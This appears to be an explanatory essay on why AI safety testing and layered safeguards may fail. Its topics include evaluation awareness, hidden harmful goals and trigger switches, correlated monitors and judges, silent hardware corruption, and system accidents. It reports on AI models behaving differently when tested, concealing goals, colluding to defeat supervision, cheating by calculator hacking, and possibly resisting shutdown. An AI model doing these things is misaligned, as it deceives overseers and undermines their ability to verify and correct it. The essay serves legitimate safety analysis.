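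Testers can also make rare failures more common and then correct their estimates for the change. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often. They weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. The method requires access to the model's internals and relies on a second model to classify answers as harmful. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), existing estimators can return zero or become consistently biased when events are rare enough.

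OpenAI has tried to make test requests more realistic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. The method correctly predicted the direction of change 84 percent of the time for kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half between releases. But overall, its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that the rates would match the previous model's. The worst forecast was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking, which was predicted to occur 1.7 times per 100,000 replies and actually occurred 35.2 times. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated software tools and the real ones, which better engineering might fix.

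The testing method was expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least about 0.003 percent of cases. With 60 billion requests a week, misbehaviour just below that threshold could happen nearly 1.8 million times a week.

### When a model can recognise a test

All these estimates depend on the model behaving in tests as it does in use. This assumption fails under attack, because attackers search for inputs that cause failures instead of sending typical ones. It also fails if the model recognises a test and behaves differently.

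Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of real cases, but recognises nine out of ten tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will measure a failure rate of 0.1 percent, a tenth of the true rate. More tests of the same kind will only make them more confident in the wrong figure.

Models can already tell tests from real use much of the time. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 413 records of tests and 333 records of real use, and asked which was which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored higher than the company's other models.

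A model that can recognise a test won't necessarily behave differently in it, and the evidence on whether models do is mixed. Großmann cites an experiment in which models trained on descriptions of safety evaluations refused more harmful requests on safety benchmarks, which suggests that recognition can inflate scores. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a comparison of 25 models in which only five changed their compliance rate by more than 1 percent when given reason to think someone was observing them. It also cites work that found little effect on behaviour when a model stated that it was in a test.

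*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one leading model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. Realistic tests help. When Williams and colleagues replayed conversations, models suspected a test about as often as they did in real use. But this method works only for situations that have already occurred, and there are no conversations to replay from a system that controls power stations in forty countries.

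### Behaviour that fits every test so far

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues that no amount of testing can solve the problem in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, a Scientific American opinion article that draws on his academic work. He argues that people can put a language model in an unlimited number of situations, and tests cover only a tiny fraction of them. A model might have learned to tell people the truth, or it might have learned to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Everything the model did before that date would fit both rules.

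The date has passed, but anyone can write the same rule with a later date. Infinitely many harmful rules fit any record of good behaviour, however long. Arvan concludes that researchers can't know whether a model has learned a harmful interpretation of its goals until the model misbehaves.

Arvan's argument applies to all learning from experience. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point in the 1950s. Every emerald that anyone has examined fits both the rule that emeralds are green and the rule that they are green if first examined before 2050 and blue otherwise. People still expect green emeralds because they consider the second rule much less probable. Even infinitely many harmful rules can have a small total probability. If their probabilities are 1/2,000, 1/4,000, 1/8,000 and so on, they add up to 1 in 1,000. Arvan's argument therefore rules out certainty, but it doesn't support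 his further claim that a misaligned model would *probably* hide its goals until it could do harm. How probable that is depends on what such models are like.

A capable model with a harmful goal would have a reason to behave well until nobody could stop it, which makes good behaviour in tests much weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a model has a hidden harmful goal. If a model with such a goal would pass every test, passing leaves the chance at 1 percent. If testing would reveal the goal half the time, passing lowers the chance to about 0.5 percent. Running more tests therefore helps only if a harmful model might fail them.

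Arvan proposes managing AI systems as societies manage people, with policing and incentives. Arvan thus seems to concede that a society can function without certainty about its members' goals. However, a person usually has less power to escape the police than Arvan fears a future AI system would have.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the problem more formally. The theorem has three assumptions:

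1. Testers observe the model in only a finite set of interactions.
2. The model's behaviour can depend on cues that are associated with testing.
3. Two possible sets of underlying goals or rules would produce the same behaviour throughout the tests and different behaviour elsewhere.

It follows that no test of behaviour in that set can determine which of the two the model has, because every test record is equally likely under both. The probability of a record is the product of the probabilities of the testers' moves and the model's replies, and these are the same in either case.

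This is correct, but it depends almost entirely on the third assumption. If two models behave identically in every test, the tests can't tell them apart, even without the second assumption. The theorem also doesn't estimate how likely training is to produce the harmful model. Santos-Grueiro describes it as a conditional limit and accepts that tests can find failures and reduce risk. The cues make the third assumption more plausible because they give a model something to base its change of behaviour on.

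Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much such cues can change behaviour:

V ≤ √(2I)

The probability of any behaviour can differ between testing and use only by an amount limited by how much information cues give the model about which one it is in. If testing and use are equally likely, perfect knowledge is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. With 0.005 nats, the probability of a harmful action could differ by at most 10 percentage points. To guarantee a difference of no more than one in a million, testers would have to reduce the information to 5 × 10⁻¹³ nats. Making tests more realistic can therefore rule out large changes in behaviour, but this limit can't realistically rule out the small ones that matter at scale.

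In a simulated example, agents cross a grid with patches of lava. Every test layout has guardrails around the bridge, but only half of the deployment layouts do. One agent always tries to avoid the lava, while another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs, the two failed at nearly the same rate, 0.009 percent for the careful agent and 0.008 percent for the other. In deployment, the careful agent failed 0.024 percent of the time and the other failed 48.4 percent of the time.

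Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to output "refuse" after one introductory message and "comply" after another. It did so perfectly on new requests, but when the introductory messages were reworded, it gave the intended answer only 15.9 percent of the time and usually gave neither answer in the expected form. This shows that a model can contain such a switch, but this one was trained in deliberately. It also suggests that testers could expose a crude switch by varying the cues.

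### Evidence from inside the model

Testers can examine a model's parameters as well as its behaviour. A model that is truthful until a certain date and a model that is always truthful must differ in their parameters or in what they receive as input. Even if testers can't tell the two apart from past conversations, they might be able to from the parameters. Santos-Grueiro says testers would need evidence of this kind to overcome the limit of behavioural testing.

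Arvan rejects this reply because researchers can study a model's internals in only a few situations, and the model might learn something harmful later. His first objection is too strong. Inspection can reveal a mechanism that would cause failures in situations researchers haven't studied, just as an engineer who finds a timer wired to a detonator can predict the explosion. His second objection is fair for systems that keep learning or store memories, since an inspection applies only to the system as it was at the time.

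In practice, a model's internal activity is hard to interpret. Li and colleagues review studies in which researchers could detect from this activity whether a model was processing a test, and could change its safety-related behaviour by altering the activity. This is better evidence than asking the model, which may recognise a test without mentioning it. However, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a warning that such detectors may be picking up the format of a prompt instead of the model's recognition of a test.

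If a search of the model's internals finds no switch, the developer still needs to know how likely the search was to find one if it existed. Researchers can measure this on models in which they have planted a switch, as Santos-Grueiro did, but a switch that arose during ordinary training might look quite different.

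## Safeguards that fail together, including through shared hardware

A developer who can't rule out a hidden switch can still add other safeguards, in the hope that one will stop the model if it misbehaves. Engineers call this defence in depth. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) explain it using the psychologist James Reason's comparison of layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but an accident gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up.

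Suppose an AI agent controls the valves in a chemical plant. Its training teaches it to refuse dangerous instructions, a second model reads each command before it takes effect, and a filter blocks commands outside fixed limits. Each safeguard misses 1 percent of dangerous commands. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the others no more likely, the chance that all three miss the same command is

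0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Dung and Mai imagine ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion times. If each technique fails exactly when the others do, they fail together one time in ten, and nine of them are useless.

### How shared causes limit the benefit of more layers

Real safeguards usually fall between these extremes. In functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with protective systems such as emergency shutdowns, engineers often use the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each safeguard's failures have a cause that disables all the safeguards at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If each safeguard fails with probability q, the chance that n similar safeguards all fail is close to

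βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

The table uses q = 1 percent.

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β is 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

The first term doesn't contain n, so adding more safeguards of the same kind can't reduce it. With β at 10 percent, the term is 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 1,000. Halving β would reduce the chance of joint failure to about one in 2,000.

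The IEC's general standard on functional safety, IEC 61508, includes a checklist for estimating β. A design gets a lower β if, for example, its safeguards are physically separate or work on different principles. Estimates usually fall between about 0.5 and 10 percent. AI safeguards have no comparable record of failures, so the 10 percent used here is only an illustration. The model is also crude, because some shared causes disable only two of three safeguards.

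### Twenty-seven programs written separately

One way to avoid shared causes of failure is to have different people build each safeguard. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this approach in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor against an incoming missile. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran it on a million more.

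Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99 percent of the time. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed together, about ten times as many as expected if their failures had been independent. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

Programmers who had never spoken to one another made equivalent mistakes. For instance, some compared two angles by comparing their cosines, which is mathematically correct but can go wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had shown in 1985 why programs fail together even when nothing connects the programmers. If some cases are harder than others, separate programs tend to fail on the hard ones.

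Suppose two safeguards each miss 0.1 percent of easy cases and 1.9 percent of hard ones, and half of all cases are hard. Each misses 1 percent overall. The chance that both miss the same case is

(0.001² + 0.019²) / 2 = 0.000181

or about one in 5,500, instead of the one in 10,000 that simple multiplication gives.

Redundancy still helped considerably in Knight and Leveson's experiment. An average program failed about 700 times in a million tests, while three programs voting by majority failed about 37 times. This is a 19-fold improvement, but it would have been more than 600-fold if the programs had failed independently.

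### Failure modes that alignment techniques share

Dung and Mai ask the same question about alignment techniques, mostly by argument because there is little data. They define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety, and choose seven that could affect many techniques:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the "safety tax", which is the extra cost or lost performance that safety requires.
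- AI capabilities become extreme or improve in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- AI systems collude to defeat checks that use one system to supervise another.
- Someone creates the conditions for "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
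- Models draw dangerous lessons from alignment training, such as behaving well only in situations like those they trained on.

The comparison covers seven techniques. Two train a model on feedback, one using feedback from humans and the other using feedback from another AI. In weak-to-strong training, a less capable supervisor labels examples for a more capable model. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters the internal activity associated with concepts such as honesty. In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems, and a new system then learns from their combined work. Scientist AI is a proposed design that explains the world and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals.

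| Technique | Safety tax | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to judge | Dangerous lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
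| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

"Yes" means that the technique is prone to the failure mode. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have identical rows, and human feedback differs from them only on collusion. Using all three would still leave the other five technical problems uncovered. These three are also the easiest to add to companies' existing training methods. Scientist AI is the only technique that isn't prone to dangerous lessons from alignment training, because it doesn't rely on that training.

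Dung and Mai judge two methods less favourably in their text than in their table. They write that systems built by iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, and they count capability jumps as a failure mode of Scientist AI.

The safety tax column, unlike the others, covers reasons developers might not use a technique rather than reasons it would fail once in use. If developers have fully implemented every method, they have already accepted the tax, so Scientist AI and iterated amplification look better than they do today. However, part of the tax may be a less capable system, which limits how much this helps anyone who wants an AGI.

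The table can't show how strongly failures are correlated. Two techniques may both be vulnerable to deception but fail at different levels of it, and a very rare shared failure mode matters less than a common unshared one. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and leave out monitoring, testing and legal controls, which may well fail for other reasons.

They recommend giving priority to techniques whose failures differ from those of the leading ones, even if they are somewhat less reliable. For example, suppose an existing safeguard misses 1 percent of dangerous cases. If a new safeguard also misses 1 percent overall, but misses half of the cases the old one misses, both miss one dangerous case in 200. If the new safeguard instead misses 10 percent, independently of the old one, both miss one in 1,000.

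Dung and Mai also suggest that publicly funded projects pursue Scientist AI and iterated amplification, since private companies are unlikely to accept the alignment tax. Companies could study how to combine debate with their current training and add representation engineering. According to the table, debate and representation engineering definitely share only one failure mode, in which models learn dangerous lessons from alignment training. Dung and Mai consider this one of the most pressing research problems. They would keep some techniques in reserve, for example in case models start to resist shutdown.

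### Language models that make the same mistakes

Developers often use one language model to check another, and a checker from a different company might seem independent of the model it checks. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models from different companies make different mistakes. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer among the questions both got wrong.

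On the smaller leaderboard, the pairs agreed 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the larger one, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. A model from Google and one from Writer, another AI company, gave the same wrong answer 99.87 percent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

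Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers controlled for company and design. This affects AI judges, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it grades marks the wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the judge's own company.

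Some of the agreement probably comes from questions with one especially plausible wrong answer. That agreement still matters, since a mistake every model is prone to is a shared cause of failure. But the measure shows only how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Two monitors that can only approve or block will always match when both miss a dangerous command, so a safety engineer needs to know how often both miss the same one.

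Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that is closer to this. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would show:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 0 means that two models agree no more than independence predicts, and 1 means that they always agree. If two monitors are each right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong in 82 percent of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If the actual figure is 91 percent, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5, and both monitors are wrong in 5.5 percent of cases instead of 1 percent. The full version of the measure also distinguishes between different wrong answers and accounts for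 each model's confidence.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. In the more accurate groups, the models' mistakes were more alike. The researchers also had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others. One judge, from Alibaba's Qwen family, marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, although that model scored 41 percent on multiple-choice versions of the questions. The same judge marked 67 percent of a Llama model's answers as correct, and that model scored 51 percent on the multiple-choice versions. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

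Both papers study models from early 2025 or before, and exam questions differ from attacks on a power grid. Goel and colleagues caution that their findings are correlational and that the link between accuracy and similar mistakes needs an explanation. Still, the results make it hard to assume that two capable models from different companies are independent checks on each other. Goel and colleagues also mention a case unrelated to judging, in which researchers proposed unlearning dangerous knowledge as a complement to training a model to refuse, but later work found that the two methods operate in similar ways.

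### Processors that return wrong answers

Even safeguards that use very different methods run on computers. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes silent data corruption as a hardware fault that produces an incorrect result without triggering an error signal. The incorrect result goes into the next calculation without the operator getting the warning that a crash would give. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) lists manufacturing defects, ageing parts and, less often on the ground, radiation among the causes.

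Companies with very large data centres were among the first to study the problem at scale. In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported a few faulty processor cores for every several thousand machines. One core encrypted data incorrectly, but the error cancelled out when the same core decrypted the data, so a test of the encryption on that core alone would have found nothing wrong. Decrypting the data on any other core produced gibberish.

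*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) describes how rows went missing from a database at Meta because a defective processor miscalculated certain powers of numbers. The machines' logs and health reports showed no fault, and engineers had to reduce a 430,000-line test program to 60 lines to isolate the defect. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes ways to look for such faults across hundreds of thousands of machines. Meta estimated in 2025 that silent corruption affects about one device in a thousand, compared with one in a million for random bit flips, which used to be engineers' main concern.

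AI training is especially exposed because thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic, work on one model for weeks. Altenbernd and colleagues collected companies' own reports of such disruptions. Google had them every one to two weeks while training its Gemini models, and Meta recorded six in a 54-day run on about 16,000 GPUs, or about one per 3.5 million GPU-hours.

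The newest large count comes from ByteDance. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a detection system over 35 million GPU-hours of training and found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs. That is about one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or one every eight days on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. All these figures include only corruption that somebody noticed. The online notes *Silent data corruption* point out that Google doesn't say exactly how it detects these events or whether it catches the smaller errors.

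### What the error checks miss

Memory chips commonly store extra bits that let the computer correct one flipped bit and detect two. Altenbernd and colleagues explain that this method can miss three or more flipped bits and doesn't protect the calculation itself. Engineers can add checksums to matrix multiplication, which makes up much of a model's work, but similar checks are difficult or impossible to design for many other operations. Ordinary rounding also disturbs the checksums. Lei and colleagues reduce this problem by checking at higher precision.

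Training software usually raises an alarm if a number becomes infinite or undefined. Most of the incidents that Lei and colleagues found did not set off this alarm, because the wrong result was still an ordinary number.

Engineers also test chips before and between jobs, but these tests miss a substantial share of defective chips. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance and report that standard synthetic tests missed more than 60 percent of defective devices. Lei and colleagues, also at ByteDance, say that a manufacturer's diagnostic tool catches about 70 percent. The figures may differ because the teams used different tests or devices.

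Tests can miss faulty chips partly because some faults appear only after months of use. Only a quarter of the faults that Zheng and colleagues tracked appeared in tests before the GPUs went into service, and 40 percent appeared around a year later. A faulty chip may also work almost all the time. Some of the defective GPUs failed every time engineers repeated the calculation that had exposed them, but others failed as rarely as once in 100 million repeats. Meta (2022) found that, within 15 days, quick tests on machines in use in its data centres caught 70 percent of the faults that slower tests might take six months to find. Only the slower tests could detect the other 30 percent.

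Developers can also watch the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, because some corruption makes it jump. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) traces several sudden jumps to a single GPU. But *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) reports training runs on machines with real faults in which the loss stayed close to normal while the model's parameters drifted away from their correct values.

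Xia and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into two small models to see which ones did lasting damage. The most damaging were errors in the calculations that determine how much weight the model gives each earlier word. These errors barely affected the loss at first, but left it furthest from normal at the end of training. Xia and colleagues therefore run those calculations twice and use checks that need less computation elsewhere, which adds between 1.65 and 6.76 percent to the running time.

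Deliberately injected errors may not resemble real ones, though. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped one bit at a time, but *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults inside a GPU and found that only a minority of the bit-flip errors involved a single bit.

### Whether hardware faults could defeat several safeguards

None of these works measured whether corruption during training weakens a model's safety behaviour. Random damage seems more likely to make a model slightly worse at everything than to give it a harmful goal. But the results show that a developer can follow a training method exactly and still end up with a different model from the one the method should produce, with no sign of the difference in the loss.

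Hardware faults are unlikely to make safeguards in use fail together by coincidence. If one chip in 1,000 is defective and a defective chip gets one safety check in a million wrong, each check fails for this reason once in a billion times. Two checks running on separate chips would then both fail on the same request about once in 10¹⁸ times.

If the second check repeats the first on the same chip and the same input triggers the same fault, the joint failure rate is one in a billion again, and the second check adds no protection against that fault. Xia and colleagues assume that a temporary fault won't affect both runs in the same way. But Lei and colleagues traced every corruption they detected to a permanent defect in a particular GPU. These defects depended on the numbers involved but didn't show up every time, so a repeat on the same chip would often, but not always, reveal the error.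 Zheng and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing a suspect GPU's results with those of healthy machines.

Separate machines don't help if every chip has the same design flaw. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor divided certain numbers incorrectly. Entries were missing from a table built into the chip, so every affected Pentium made the same errors. Chips from a second manufacturer would protect against this kind of flaw, but they will have defects of their own, as the faulty AMD processor shows.

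### A bug that rewarded the worst text

Ordinary software is probably a more serious shared cause of failure than hardware, because a bug, unlike a worn-out chip, is present in every copy. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI describe such a bug in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They were training a language model to write text that people would rate highly. As is usual, a second model predicted the ratings and supplied the reward.

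Someone reorganised the code and accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write whatever people would rate lowest. The reversed reward alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also changed the sign of another term in the training formula, so the model continued to write fluent English. The instructions told raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

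The raters had done their job, and the second model had learned what they disliked. Better ratings would have made the result worse by identifying more precisely what to avoid. More safeguards of the same kind, such as extra raters or a second reward model, would have failed for the same reason if their scores had passed through the same line of code. Someone who read samples during training and could stop the run would have caught the problem within minutes. Ziegler and colleagues suggest a mechanism like the cord that any worker in a Toyota factory can pull to stop the production line.

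Several safeguards in an AI system may depend on the same code without anyone planning it. In the chemical plant, the monitor and the filter might both use the same small program to read the agent's commands. If that program drops everything after the thousandth character, both safeguards will miss a dangerous instruction that comes later, even if they otherwise work differently.

### How much diversity restores

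A good deal of evidence suggests that developers can restore most of the benefit of combining safeguards by choosing ones with little in common. Even the 27 student programs, which shared a specification and a style of training, gave a 19-fold improvement in groups of three. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed mathematically in 1989 that safeguards that work in different ways could fail together less often than independent ones would.

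In the earlier example, both safeguards were weak on the same hard cases. Suppose instead that a language model checks commands and misses 1.9 percent of those written in a rare programming language but 0.1 percent of the rest, and an engineer who knows that language has the opposite weakness. If half of the commands are of each kind, both still miss 1 percent overall, but the chance that both miss the same command is

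0.019 × 0.001 = 0.000019

or about one in 53,000. Independence would give only one in 10,000.

Containment is a good candidate for a safeguard that keeps working when others fail. Moon and Varshney's verified software blocks forbidden file requests whether or not the model is aligned, so it would still block them if training failed and the monitor was fooled at the same time.

Different kinds of safeguards can still share a specification, and therefore its omissions. If nobody thought of a reaction between two chemicals in the plant, the model's training won't cover it, the monitor won't check for it, and the filter will have no limit to enforce. Adding another kind of safeguard helps only if its designers think of something the others missed.

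An attacker, or a model trying to get past its safeguards, can also cause them to fail together. The multiplication assumes that dangerous commands arrive roughly at random, but an attacker looks for commands that every safeguard handles badly and can try many times. With the two safeguards that are weak on the same cases, an attacker who sends 10,000 different hard commands has a 97 percent chance of getting at least one through both. With the complementary pair, the chance is about 17 percent. Diversity therefore helps against attackers too, but a joint failure rate of one in 53,000 offers much less protection against repeated attempts than it appears to.

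### Measuring independence

Developers could measure independence by sending the same set of dangerous commands to every safeguard and counting how often several miss the same one. Goel and colleagues' κ then has a simple meaning. If two safeguards each miss a share q of the commands, both miss

q² + κq(1 − q)

With q at 1 percent and κ at 0.1, this is about one in 917, almost the same as the beta-factor model gives for a β of 10 percent. For two equally good safeguards with low miss rates, κ can therefore be used to estimate β.

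Testing the second safeguard only on commands the first has missed takes less work, especially if the second is a person. Suppose the monitor misses 300 of 30,000 dangerous commands and a human reviewer catches all 300. By the rule of three, the reviewer probably misses no more than 1 percent of what the monitor misses, so the two together miss at most about one in 10,000. Showing that a third safeguard is equally independent would require 300 commands that both the monitor and the reviewer had missed. If they miss one in 10,000, finding those 300 would take 3 million dangerous commands. Developers can avoid this much testing only by assuming that the safeguards are independent.

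Developers could also test whether safeguards depend on the same components by causing faults on purpose, as hardware researchers do when they flip bits to see which checks detect the errors. In a test copy of the system, a developer could disable a shared program, corrupt a configuration file or reverse a sign, then record which safeguards still work. This finds shared dependence without waiting for a rare accident, but only through components the developer already knows about.

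A list of shared suppliers and parts is a reasonable starting point, but it won't be enough. In Kim and colleagues' data, company, accuracy and the other recorded characteristics explained about a third to three-fifths of the variation in how often models shared mistakes. A list of suppliers would have shown the Google and Writer models as separate, even though a comparison of their answers found almost exactly the same mistakes.

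## Accidents among parts that each work as designed

Even safeguards with nothing in common have to operate alongside one another and the rest of the system. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander, apparently because two parts that worked correctly were dangerous in combination. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, explain that the landing legs produced a false signal as they unfolded during descent. The software, written as the programmers had been instructed, treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines in mid-air.

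This was a system accident, in which harm arises from interactions among parts that each worked as designed. It differs from a component failure, in which a part breaks, as when a valve sticks, and from a common-cause failure, in which several parts fail for one shared reason. More reliable parts prevent component failures and more varied safeguards prevent many common-cause failures, but neither would have saved the lander. A backup computer running the same software would also have shut off the engines.

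The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the idea of a system accident after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He used the term more loosely, to include cases where several small failures combine. As Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* explains, his definition depends on whether the designers had anticipated the interaction. The stricter definition is more relevant to a developer who has fully implemented every safety method, because it doesn't require any part to fail.

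### Perrow's argument

Perrow set out his case in a 1984 book, also called *Normal Accidents*. It has four main steps:

1. In some systems, parts interact in more ways than designers or operators can foresee.
2. Some of these systems are also tightly coupled, so trouble spreads from part to part before anyone can understand it and intervene.
3. Systems with both properties will therefore have some accidents that nobody could foresee or prevent.
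4. Extra safeguards add interactions of their own, so they don't solve the problem and may make it worse.

Perrow concluded that people shouldn't build such systems where an accident would be extremely serious.

A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts and 161,700 groups of three. A system with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Most of these combinations are harmless, but engineers can't examine them all to find the ones that aren't. Adding one safeguard to the 100-part system creates 100 new pairs.

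Coupling is separate from complexity. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a page on an American patient-safety site, describes a tightly coupled process as one that must finish within a certain time once it has started. Many health care organisations are complex in Perrow's sense, but according to the page only hospitals are also tightly coupled.

Safeguards have caused accidents. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed in the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Princeton University Press's page for Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* cites Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped produce the meltdown. Backups can also encourage people to take risks. Dulac and colleagues write that the managers who launched the space shuttle Challenger relied partly on a second O-ring seal, which failed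 because the first one had.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that unforeseeable interactions make accidents inevitable. An interaction that nobody foresaw may do no harm, and people can protect themselves against harm without foreseeing its cause. Dulac and colleagues point out that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing every way a ship could sink.

### Designing the interactions

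Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who helped run the experiment with 27 student programs, treats safety as a problem of control. She argues that accidents happen when nobody adequately controls a broken part, an outside disturbance or an unsafe interaction. In her view, engineers should therefore start with constraints on the whole system, such as "the descent engines stay on until the lander reaches the surface". They then decide which person or machine will enforce each constraint, and check that this controller gets accurate feedback. The lander's software controlled the engines but had incorrect information about the spacecraft's position.

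The same method applies to organisations. Dulac and colleagues describe an outbreak in Walkerton, Ontario, where contaminated water made about 2,400 people ill and killed seven. The province had closed its water-testing laboratory, and no rule required the private laboratories that replaced it to report bacteria to the responsible ministries. A laboratory could therefore fulfil its contract without the officials who needed the results ever seeing them.

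Dulac and colleagues accept that complexity and tight coupling raise the risk. They mainly object that Perrow considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which is among the least effective. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material, add interlocks that block unsafe sequences, or give plugs different shapes so that nobody can connect the wrong wires.

Engineers can also make the system less complex by dividing it up. If they arrange 100 parts in ten groups of ten, and each group affects the others only through one of its parts, there are 450 pairs to check inside the groups and 45 between them, for a total of 495 instead of 4,950. Air traffic controllers similarly divide the sky into sectors, limit how they hand aircraft from one sector to the next, and keep planes far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake.

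A weakness of Leveson's account is that after any accident a critic can say somebody's control was inadequate. The account would then be true by definition, like the claim that a perfect method leaves no risk. It is useful when engineers write down the constraints in advance, but someone still has to think of the right ones, as with any specification.

Separating the parts of a system also has a drawback, because designers often couple them tightly to make the system more capable or efficient. Dulac and colleagues acknowledge that deciding how much capability or efficiency to give up goes beyond engineering. An AI system that manages forty national grids is valuable partly because it can move power between them at once. Forty separate systems would be safer in this respect but couldn't move power between grids as well.

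### What the safety record shows

Some organisations do dangerous work for years with few disasters. Researchers including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick studied American aircraft carriers, air traffic control, power grids and firefighting teams, which they called high-reliability organisations. They attributed these organisations' records to a shared commitment to safety, many backups, constant learning, and central rules combined with local authority. On a carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

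Dulac and colleagues argue that this only seems to contradict Perrow, because the researchers mostly studied the wrong systems for testing his theory. Air traffic control is loosely coupled by design, and a carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft. They also object to Roberts's test, which counts the times an organisation could have failed catastrophically but didn't, because almost any hazardous organisation can claim tens of thousands of such occasions. They would instead compare accident rates for a given activity, and they say the rate for carrier landings is fairly high. Leveson is defending her own theory here, but the objection about coupling is strong.

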